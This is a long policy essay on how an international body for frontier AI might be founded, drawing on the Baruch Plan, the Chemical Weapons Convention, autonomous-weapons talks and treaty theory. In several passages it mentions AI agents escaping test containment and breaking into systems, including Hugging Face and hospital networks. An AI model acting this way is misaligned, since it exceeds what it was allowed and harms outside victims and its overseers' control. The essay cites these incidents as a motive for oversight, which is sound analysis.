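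The Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead directly to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch took this idea from the State Department's Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which concluded that inspection alone would not work. An inspector at a national uranium plant has to find out what the uranium is for. If only the Authority may run such plants, a national plant is itself proof of a violation, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains.

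Baruch added penalties, which states would fix in advance for five offences, from illegally possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. No country could use its veto to escape punishment. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, and warned that "the bomb does not wait upon debate". Time's *international faces to the sun*, published in the same period, reported that delegates received the speech warmly but that many privately called the veto clause unrealistic.

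The order of steps caused as much trouble as the veto. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once an adequate control system was operating. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans gave up nothing comparable. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium reserves and of its progress in research. It would have to reveal both, and the United States could then decide whether to continue. A survey would also show American bomber crews where to find Soviet facilities.

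Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

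Soviet officials knew that their position looked weak. In October a scientific adviser warned that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether, according to documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

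At the end of December the Commission voted on a report that included Baruch's proposals. The report called for one comprehensive treaty, with the ban on atomic weapons as only one part, according to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan had no prospect of being adopted, according to the Department of Energy's *international control*, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

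The attempt to write a full charter was at most partly to blame for this. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure had several causes, and that fewer would have been enough. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years and to help them in other negotiations. Both governments also used the talks for propaganda. A modest scheme for reporting accidents at atomic plants would not have stopped either government from building bombs.

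Zaidi and Dafoe also consider the dispute over the veto strategically unimportant. If a great power had secretly built bombs, the only serious response would have been to threaten war, and a veto could not have prevented other countries from doing that. This reasoning doesn't apply well to AI, because an international AI body would use milder penalties, such as suspending a certificate, and those would depend on a vote.

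The Acheson-Lilienthal report also relied partly on "denaturing", adding another isotope to reactor fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Other scientists soon called this impractical, and Baruch said that the public had overestimated it. He did want the Authority to keep re-examining the line between dangerous and harmless activities. Negotiators on AI will face the same temptation to build a treaty around a safeguard that looks promising but has hardly been tried.

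*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have taken from this history, cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. China would probably raise this objection to MacAskill's draft treaty, which has an American majority. But China has its own frontier AI companies, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think that parity between the superpowers would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

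### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Negotiators on chemical weapons started with more agreement and still needed 24 years. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned using them in war, though many countries reserved the right to retaliate with them. The disarmament conference in Geneva took up a wider ban in 1968 and finished the text in September 1992.

Inspections were the hardest part of the Chemical Weapons Convention to agree on. In 1984 the United States proposed that inspectors should be able to go anywhere at short notice, and many observers suspected that it was counting on the Soviet Union to refuse. Three years later the Soviet government accepted mandatory inspections. American officials then began to worry about foreign inspectors visiting secret American sites, and argued for limits on inspections.

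The result was "managed access". A government must let inspectors into a challenged site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It must then show in other ways that it is complying. This compromise would be hard to copy for frontier AI, because an inspector who wants to know how a company contains its agents during testing will not learn much from a data centre whose computers are logged off.

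The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993, and 130 governments signed it in the first three days. It needed ratification by any 65 countries and came into force on 29 April 1997. The United States ratified it four days earlier. The American chemical industry had lobbied for ratification, partly because members would soon have to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members. Russia joined later that year.

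Each member has to declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch the weapons being destroyed and routinely visit factories. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Letting inspections go ahead by default is a useful model for any body that has to act quickly.

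Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably because a failed search would embarrass the accuser and invite a challenge in return. Congress also limited inspections in the United States by letting the president refuse them on national security grounds and barring inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

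The Chemical Weapons Convention handles new technology better than a fixed threshold does. It bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, and its lists determine only what members must declare and what inspectors visit. The ban therefore covered novichok nerve agents before members added them to the lists in 2019, after the attempted murder of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. For AI, a ban based on intent would cover deliberate misuse but miss accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which nobody at OpenAI intended.

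Syria showed how much the system depends on honest declarations. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Syria, facing possible American air strikes, joined the convention under a deal between Washington and Moscow. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country by June 2014, but it had not declared everything. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the chemical weapons organisation held the Syrian government responsible. Russia ended their mandate with a veto in the Security Council.

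The convention's members then got around the veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that the convention did not allow this, but such decisions need only two-thirds of the votes and no country can veto them. In 2021 members also suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither decision disarmed Syria, which offered full cooperation only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

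This is some of the best evidence for the charter-first approach. The members could outvote Russia and add a power because they had agreed on the voting rule 25 years earlier, before anyone knew which country it would hurt.

### Autonomous weapons and the rule of consensus

Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Governments have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They held informal meetings from 2014 and set up a group of government experts that began work in 2017. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

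In 2026 the experts finally agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted formal negotiations to open at the convention's review conference in Geneva that November. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

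The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so "develop" replaced it in the mandate. The experts have two more years to write an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how countries were carrying out the existing convention.

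Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher and campaigner, complained in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had again settled for talking. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch had accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus against progress in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

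The voting rule explains why a proposal with so much support made no progress, but a majority vote would not have made the United States or Russia sign. Supporters of strict rules could follow the example of the campaign against landmines. After the same convention produced weak rules on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed a complete ban in December 1997. More than 160 countries joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. Between late 2025 and early 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left because they feared a Russian attack. Willing states can agree on a charter quickly, but they may leave it when a rival outside it becomes threatening.

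Compliance would be hard to check in any forum. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and its owner can change that software after an inspection.

These talks are not clear evidence against the charter-first approach, since governments have never had a charter to vote on. They have mostly taken small steps, including expert meetings and a list of eleven guiding principles in 2019. Those steps have helped clarify the subject but have not given any country the right to demand an explanation from another.

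### Did the successful charters ask for anything valuable?

Critics of the charter-first approach can argue that the Chemical Weapons Convention succeeded because the superpowers no longer wanted the weapons. Gas drifts with the wind, soldiers in masks and protective suits can keep fighting, and nuclear weapons were a much stronger deterrent. Congress ordered the destruction of the old American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they had. The UN Charter didn't require the great powers to give up any weapon, and they rejected proposals to restrict weapons they valued, such as atomic bombs and autonomous weapons.

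Frontier AI looks more valuable than any of these. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after an attack, while the value of AI has no obvious plateau. AI is also already a major commercial technology, which atomic energy was not in 1946. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. It found no political interest in anything as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Leaders have since shown more interest by launching the Call for Control, but those of the United States and China were not among them.

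The comparison with chemicals is less discouraging if one considers the industry as well as the weapons. Chemical manufacturing is extremely valuable, and the convention let it continue while opening its factories to inspectors. A charter for AI could likewise concentrate on outcomes that no leading power wants, such as agents escaping from a test and breaking into hospital computer systems. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that the Baruch Plan failed because countries resist giving up sovereignty, and that treaties should make doing so politically easier. Forethought applies a similar idea to its joint AI project by limiting other countries' say to a few decisions.

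But useful and dangerous products are harder to separate in AI than in chemistry. Chemistry has some overlap, since chlorine purifies drinking water and Syrian forces also dropped it on towns. In AI, an intelligence agency may want to buy the same hacking ability that lets a model break out of a test. The leading powers would therefore be much more likely to accept a charter that required secure testing and prompt warnings to victims than one that banned the ability itself.

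Defenders of a charter can also reply that if the United States will not give up a valuable advantage in a treaty, it is unlikely to give it up at the fourth or fifth step of a gradual approach. Under either approach, its interests would have to change first, and they might change quickly after a disaster. Chemical weapons negotiators had been drafting texts for years when the Cold War ended, so they could finish soon afterwards. On this view, governments should write a full AI charter now, even if the most important countries will not sign it yet.

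This is a good reason to start drafting early, but it matters who drafts. The United States and the Soviet Union helped to write both the UN Charter and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the texts reflected much of what they could accept. Experts from the states that answered Norway and Finland's call could prepare a charter for AI, but without American and Chinese officials taking part, they would have to guess which clauses those two governments would accept.

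## Does a shallow first agreement help or hinder a deeper one?

Political scientists call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses depth in this sense. Suppose AI companies already warn foreign victims of a break-in within 10 days. A treaty requiring them to do so within 15 days would be shallow, even if it ran to 200 pages and had its own court. A one-page promise to halt training whenever a model escapes from a test would be deep if states kept it.

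Theorists disagree about whether shallow agreements lead to deeper ones, mainly because they disagree about what changes after the first agreement. States may learn how the rules work, but also who benefits from them.

### Starting with the most willing states

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) made an influential argument for starting with few members. When states want different amounts of cooperation, those that want the most should found the body, agree on demanding rules, and admit other states only as they become willing to accept those rules. This can produce a deeper agreement than if every state had joined at the beginning.

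A simplified example shows why. Five countries want AI testing rules with a strictness of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 out of ten, and every decision needs consensus. If all five negotiate together, the least willing country can hold the rule at 2. If the three countries that want the strictest rules go first, they can start at 6, the lowest level any of them wants. The other two may join once staying outside is worse for them than accepting the stricter rule. Loosening the rule also needs consensus, so they cannot bring it back down to 2 after joining.

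This argument supports having few members, but it doesn't support weak rules. An incident-reporting scheme open to all UN members on easy terms would do the opposite of what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend, because the least willing members could block every later step.

Gilligan (2004) replied that the big post-war organisations did not grow this way. The GATT admitted India, which was among the most protectionist countries, and gave its members' former colonies easy entry. The International Monetary Fund's founders also wanted as many members as possible, whether or not those countries supported stable exchange rates. Gilligan argued that a wide membership dilutes the rules only if every member has to follow the same ones. In trade, each country can promise its own tariff cuts, so a reluctant member need not hold back the others. This is less helpful for frontier AI, because a government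 worried about a race wants its rivals to face the same limit.

There is some evidence of dilution even in trade. Bearce and Eldredge's *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* used statistical models of trade between pairs of countries and found that the GATT and the WTO each did less to promote trade among members as membership grew.

Starting an AI agreement with only the willing countries is a problem because many of them would give up very little by accepting strict rules. Norway and Kenya, for example, could easily agree to halt dangerous training runs because they have none. Their agreement would put pressure on the United States only if a large market such as the EU joined them.

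### What a state can gain by holding out

States that want to cooperate still have to choose between several possible agreements. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, separates this problem from that of enforcing the agreement they choose. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with one another for a long time, because a state that cheats then has more to lose. Fearon accepts this, but adds that a long future also makes good terms more valuable, so states have more reason to hold out for them.

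Suppose a government would gain 1 unit more each year under its preferred voting rule than under its rival's. The discount factor, d, is what a unit received next year is worth today. Having the preferred rule permanently is then worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1−d), which is 2 units if d is 0.5 and 10 units if d is 0.9.

Now suppose that each year without an agreement leaves the government 3 units worse off than accepting its rival's rule would. If it holds out for a year and wins, it gets the better rule only from the following year, so the prize falls to 1 or 9.

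| Discount factor | Value of the better rule from today | Value after a year's delay | Is a delay costing 3 worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | No, even if the rival is certain to give in |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Yes, if the chance that the rival gives in is above one in three |

In Fearon's own continuous-time model, two states each hold out, hoping the other will give in first, and both lose something for as long as they disagree. When the two possible deals differ by 1 unit a year, the expected delay in years is 1/(r(c₁+c₂)), where r is the yearly discount rate and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses from non-cooperation. In his example, r is 10 per cent and each state loses 5 units a year, so the expected delay is one year and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63 per cent. These figures describe the slowest outcome the model allows, and in others one state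 may give in immediately.

If each state lost only 1 unit a year, the same formula would give an expected delay of five years. A government that sees little harm in having no international AI body can therefore bargain for a long time. A serious incident might shorten the talks by increasing that harm.

A permanent charter with strong powers would make good terms more valuable. Fearon draws the paradoxical conclusion that states may find it harder to agree on how to build an institution the stronger they expect it to be. When many states are negotiating, they can partly solve this problem by threatening to go ahead without any state that holds out. But the threat works only if the agreement can succeed without that state. Other governments could found an AI body without Norway, but a body without the United States would leave out most of the companies they wanted to oversee.

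The model's biggest simplification is that it allows only two deals. If negotiators can split the difference, bargaining theory gives no clear prediction, and in some models they settle at once. Fearon thinks standoffs are still common, partly because each new offer may require a new compromise at home. In the GATT's Kennedy Round, for example, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. Fearon also acknowledges that it is very hard to measure how much leaders value the future, so cases like this illustrate his theory more than they test it.

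### Agreements with an end date

A time limit reduces what a government can gain by holding out for the voting rule it prefers. If the disputed rule will expire three years from today, then at a discount factor of 0.9 the better version is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71, instead of 10. A year's delay leaves only 1.71 of that, less than the 3 units the government loses by delaying. It should accept its rival's rule and try again when that rule expires.

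In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that time limits also help states deal with uncertainty. States that expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how it will divide the gains can sign for a limited period, see what happens and renegotiate. Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members first accepted for 25 years and made permanent in 1995. Renegotiation has drawbacks, so it makes sense only if states are very uncertain at the start and can later tell whether the agreement caused the results they see.

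The second condition would be hard to meet in AI. A company that released a new model every 150 days would release about seven during a three-year agreement. If serious incidents fell by half in that time, the cause might be the reporting rules, better test environments or a change in how companies train their agents.

A time limit can also frighten a state that expects to be weaker when the agreement expires. Tingley explains that the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The more the other side values the future, the more reason it has to choose a damaging conflict now. If Chinese officials believe that American companies will soon have systems that greatly speed up AI research, a three-year agreement would force China to negotiate renewal from a weaker position, and China might prefer to race. Temporary agreements are therefore much better suited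 to states that are unsure how a rule will work than to states that expect the balance of power to change.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan reached almost the opposite conclusion about permanent rules in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). People choosing a general rule that will last for decades cannot easily predict how it will affect them, so they have a reason to choose one they could accept in any position. A government that does not know whether it will one day accuse another state or be accused itself will probably want a fair hearing for both sides.

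Oran Young, a political scientist who studied environmental agreements, applied the "veil of uncertainty" to international institutions in 1989. He argued that governments are more likely to find arrangements everyone can accept when they cannot tell how the arrangements will affect their own interests. Defenders of a charter can use this to argue for settling the body's constitution early, before states know who will gain from each clause.

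Permanence makes agreement harder in Fearon's model and easier in Brennan and Buchanan's. Both can be right, depending on how sure a government is of its future position. Suppose the United States gains 1 unit a year from a voting rule while it has the leading AI companies and loses 1 unit a year when it does not. With a discount factor of 0.9, a government certain of keeping its lead values the rule at 10. If it puts the chance of leading in any given year at 90 per cent, the value falls to 8. At 60 per cent the value is 2, and at 50 per cent it is zero, so the government has no reason to fight for the rule.

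States can already predict some of the ways an international body for frontier AI would affect them. The US and Chinese governments know that inspectors would mostly visit their companies, and the Norwegian government knows that they would not visit any of Norway's. But nobody knows which company will have the next serious accident or which country it will harm. States may therefore find it easier to reach early agreement on warnings and appeals than on votes and inspections.

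The argument for hurrying also depends on governments becoming more certain about who will benefit from frontier AI. They will if today's leaders in AI pull further ahead. But if cheaper training methods spread frontier abilities to many more countries, governments may be less certain in 2030 than they are now, and waiting could make a fair charter easier to negotiate.

### Does good compliance mean that states are ready for more?

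Punctual reports under a first agreement on AI incidents would be almost no evidence that companies would comply with a more demanding one, though the agreement's supporters would naturally cite them as a reason to go further. Other scholars had found that states usually keep their treaties with very little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than good management and advice. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in 1996 that states may comply because they choose treaties that require little. Nobody needs to threaten a company to publish a report it would publish anyway. But if the company could gain a billion dollars by hiding an incident, the expected penalty would have to be larger than that to deter it.

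They pointed to arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which they thought had done little to change either side's weapons policies. Fearon agrees that states avoid treaties they cannot enforce, but doubts that this was the main obstacle to agreement in the early Cold War. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. Fearon interprets this as a decision to hold out for better terms.

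For AI, the two explanations call for different remedies. If Washington and Beijing both want strict limits but each fears that the other will cheat, better verification would help. If the American government expects its companies to stay ahead and thinks it can get a better deal later, verification alone won't persuade it to agree now. A reliable way to inspect training runs might even make the talks harder, since governments have more reason to fight over terms that can be enforced.

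Fearon's model also suggests that when leaders do not expect any deal to be enforceable, they may discuss ways to make monitoring possible, sign general commitments for political reasons, or avoid negotiations altogether. The Call for Control, with its promise to "explore" an institution that could enable verification, looks like a mixture of the first two.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

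*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on how treaties perform. Hoffman writes on the site Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records over ten years. They kept 224 studies that used statistics to estimate the effects of treaties between more than two countries. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to pool their results, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*.

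Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no measurable progress overall. Some treaties may have done harm, with the worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with more child labour. The researchers suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

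Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* describes a study that compared procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. The study's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the team planned to compare enforcement mechanisms before it began, so it did not just happen to notice this pattern in the data.

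This weakens the case for the lower steps of the step-by-step approach, because incident reporting is a form of transparency and peer review is a form of oversight. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these other fields are unlikely to be worth the considerable effort without enforcement.

The evidence does not fully support a charter either. Researchers found larger treaty effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal duties that follow. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect, unlike those from economic organisations such as the OECD. Larger negotiating forums also tended to produce weaker results. An agreement on penalties among a small group of states would fit these findings better than a universal charter or a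 universal reporting scheme.

The review's scores are a poor guide to how much a treaty achieved. To combine studies of very different subjects, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, so a small effect in a very large sample can score higher than a big effect in a small one. Enforcement will also look more powerful than it is if states include sanctions mainly when they already intend to comply, which is the selection problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described.

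The team also did not compare organisations that began with weak powers to those that began with strong ones. A reporting scheme might change nobody's behaviour in its first five years and still train the staff who make a later inspection system possible. The findings weaken the claim that transparency is enough, but we cannot tell from them whether it is a useful place to start.

### How early arrangements gain defenders

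Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives harder to adopt. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson explains it with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from a half to two-thirds, and after a second red it rises to three-quarters. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, another draw barely changes the mixture. The early draws, though random, therefore influence the mixture far more than the later ones.

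Institutions can behave similarly because people invest in them. A company that has trained fifty engineers to prepare models for one institute's tests will prefer a longer version of those tests to a new system. Officials build careers in the existing office, and governments with privileged access have a reason to protect it. All of them can favor keeping the arrangement without thinking it is the best one available.

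Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, argued in July 2026 that this was already happening in AI. Frontier companies were making arrangements with the governments that host them, and he expected later decisions to extend those arrangements because that would be easier than building a multilateral alternative. He gave the example of the White House, which used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's most capable model and two weeks later allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it. European officials were frustrated that Washington had made a decision affecting them.

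The later dispute over Britain's access to new American models showed that the arrangement between the companies and the British institute was less entrenched than he implied, since a request from the White House was enough to interrupt it. But the dispute also supports his argument, because it suggests that the host government's control over access is becoming the default, and other countries would find that hardest to change.

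Accascina proposes a small UN evaluation unit, built from existing UN resources, which would invite companies to give it the same voluntary access they give the British and American governments. He does not conclude that states need a full charter, and the unit would not require a new agency at the start. Path dependence is a reason to start early, and a modest body can start sooner than an ambitious one. But the unit would gain defenders too, and companies that could choose from the beginning what to show it would probably fight to keep that choice.

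### One central body or several?

Lock-in is also central to the debate about whether AI needs one main organisation. In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to compare a central body with several separate ones. A central body would have more political weight, and governments could save effort by sending experts to one set of meetings. It could also make forum shopping harder, because states would have less opportunity to choose whichever organisation has the most convenient rules. But it might be slow to adapt, and it might have to weaken its rules to attract enough members.

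They thought a well-designed central body could be useful for a coherent set of issues, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, and recommended watching whether the separate bodies learned to coordinate.

By late 2026 a government could join China's World AI Cooperation Organization, sign the Paris Call, send its institute to the international network and take part in the UN dialogue, without any of them checking what it had promised the others. Separate forums leave room for experiments, and a bad testing method in one need not spread to the rest. They also let a government choose the least demanding one and still claim to support international oversight. If several bodies adopted the same definition of a serious incident and accepted one another's reports, that would be a good sign that they could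 coordinate without a central authority.

In a later paper, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention, a treaty that states fill in with protocols over time, to separate treaties on single issues. But they warn that such a convention could be as ineffective as many earlier ones unless it includes some strong obligations from the start, on matters where states already agree. So even researchers who want international law to develop in stages see a danger in a first agreement that is shallow throughout.

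### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The theories make different predictions about what would happen after a modest AI agreement, or during talks on an ambitious one.

| Question | Prediction that favours a modest start | Prediction that favours an early charter | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Are permanent rules harder to agree on?** | Yes, because good terms are worth more | No, if states cannot tell who will gain | How long states took to agree on permanent and temporary rules, when they did and did not know who would gain |
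| **What does high compliance mean?** | States trust the system and will accept more | The rules asked for little | Whether members changed their behaviour, and whether they kept the first costly rule |
| **What happens when states revise the rules?** | They use what they have learned | Those who benefit block changes | Whether opponents drop their objections once the technical problems are solved |

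Historical data could help with the first question, but researchers would have to include failed negotiations, because a sample of signed treaties leaves out the standoffs that Fearon's model is meant to explain. They would also need to judge what each government knew at the time, which is hard to do fairly once the winners are obvious.

The other two questions could be tested on AI within a few years. If states go ahead with the incident-reporting pilot that Singapore's prime minister suggested, they could compare how quickly companies warned foreign victims before and after it began. They could also check whether companies report embarrassing incidents that no outsider had noticed, since a company has little to lose by reporting a break-in that is already in the newspapers.

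Governments' responses to the first proposal for a burdensome duty, such as letting foreign experts examine a test environment after an escape, would be even more informative. Some governments will probably object that inspectors could leak trade secrets. If the pilot had developed a secure way to handle such information and those governments then agreed, that would support Koremenos's view that states reach better agreements through learning. If they raised a new objection each time engineers solved the previous one, Pierson's explanation would look more likely.

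## Who would hold the international body itself to account?

An inspector with the power to halt training runs might halt the wrong one, or let a dangerous one continue because a powerful government asked. Someone must therefore be able to judge the international AI body and impose consequences on it. International lawyers have argued for twenty years about how to do this for organisations such as the World Bank. Their disagreement closely resembles the one between people who want to build an AI body step by step and people who want a charter first.

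### Fair procedures or a constitution?

Officials in international organisations often do the work of a national agency, such as setting standards, deciding individual cases and publishing lists that cost people money. But Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart pointed out in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005) that people usually lack the rights against these officials that they would have against an agency at home. They used the term global administrative law for the rules and practices that can fill this gap. Under these, international bodies should work openly, consult the people they affect, give reasons, stay within the law and let someone review their decisions. The idea covers informal networks of regulators and private standard-setters as well as treaty organisations, so it could apply to an AI body of either kind.

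One of their examples is a trade dispute about shrimp. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted the aim of protecting turtles but objected that American officials decided on certificates without giving applicant countries a hearing, written reasons or an appeal. The United States improved its procedure, kept the ban, and won when Malaysia challenged it again in 2001. Jurisdictional certification for AI, backed by import restrictions, would work similarly. A state that lost its certificate could ask for a hearing, reasons and an appeal, but like Malaysia it might get all three and still be shut out of the market.

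Global constitutionalists think fair procedures are not enough. Anne Peters, a German international lawyer, argued in *Compensatory Constitutionalism* (2006) that governments have moved so much power to international bodies that national constitutions no longer control it. She concluded that international law needs constitutional limits of its own. If the director of an AI body stopped a training run, an administrative lawyer would ask whether the company had a chance to respond. A constitutionalist would also ask who gave the director that power, and whether anyone should have it.

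In *Global administrative law and the constitutional ambition* (2009), Nico Krisch, one of the three who launched global administrative law, describes constitutionalism as the attempt to develop a fully justified global order, while administrative law pursues narrower ideals, especially accountability. The narrower approach can miss the most important question, which is whether the body has the right to decide at all. A body could publish excellent reasons each time it refused to license an Indian model, even if India had never agreed to give it that power. Good procedure might then make an illegitimate institution look respectable. It is also hard to say where administration ends, because a seemingly technical change, such as lowering a computing threshold, can bring a whole country's industry under the body's control.

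Krisch also objects that the constitutional approach tends to borrow grand designs from nation states, and these may fit badly with an international order that is diverse and still changing. Administrative lawyers can start on urgent problems without first agreeing on a complete design.

Critics have pushed the administrative lawyers to be more ambitious. *Global Administrative Law and Democracy* objects to separating administrative law from its democratic and constitutional foundations, even though there is no world electorate. Savino (2015), in *What if Global Administrative Law is a Normative Project?*, tries to reconcile the two schools by treating rule-making, execution and adjudication separately, because each needs a different kind of legitimacy. This distinction is useful for AI because technical skill may justify letting an engineer inspect a test environment, but it does not entitle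 the engineer to decide how much risk the rest of the world should accept.

The two schools correspond only roughly to the two ways of starting an AI body. A charter for one organisation is much narrower than a global constitutional order, and its drafters could include every procedure the administrative lawyers want. A network of institutes could adopt the same procedures without a treaty. But its members could drop the procedures whenever they became inconvenient, so outsiders would have no right to them.

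### Accountable to whom?

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish two answers to this question. Under the delegation model, officials answer to those who gave them their powers. Under the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect. The World Bank's senior officials have to resign if they severely antagonise the US government, as its former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz did. Under the delegation model, this is how accountability should work, because the United States helped create the Bank and pays for much of it. A farmer whose land will be flooded by a Bank-financed dam would probably prefer the participation model.

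People also disagree about which public the body should answer to. Krisch (2006), in *The Pluralism of Global Administrative Law*, describes national, international and cosmopolitan constituencies competing for priority. An AI inspector could face competing demands to answer to American voters, the assembly of member states and humanity as a whole.

Participation also has no obvious boundary. Grant and Keohane note that if being affected were enough to qualify, anyone who buys petrol could take part in the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. Frontier AI may affect nearly everyone, so this test would do little to help an AI body decide whom to invite.

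They identify seven mechanisms of accountability that already operate in world politics. The table applies each of them to an international AI body.

| Mechanism | Who could use it | Against whom | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchical** | The director | An inspector or other official | Dismissal or a lost promotion after a careless inspection |
| **Supervisory** | Member states, through a council | The director and the body | Narrower powers, or a new director |
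| **Fiscal** | States or companies that fund the body | The body | Budget cuts, which can punish good work as easily as bad |
| **Legal** | Companies, states and perhaps victims | The body or an official | A court or panel overturns a decision or awards damages |
| **Market** | Investors and buyers of AI products | AI companies, and the body indirectly | Buyers ignore certificates they do not trust |
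| **Peer** | Other regulators and testing institutes | The body's testers | Other institutes stop accepting their results |
| **Public reputation** | Journalists, scientists and the public | The body and its director | Embarrassment, and less willingness to cooperate |

The United States could use nearly all of these methods. Kenya would contribute too little money for a threat to withhold it to matter, and it has too few customers to influence a market. The charter could give Kenya a say on the council. Without that, Kenya would have to rely on the courts and public embarrassment, and it could go to court only if the founding states had created a court and let Kenya use it.

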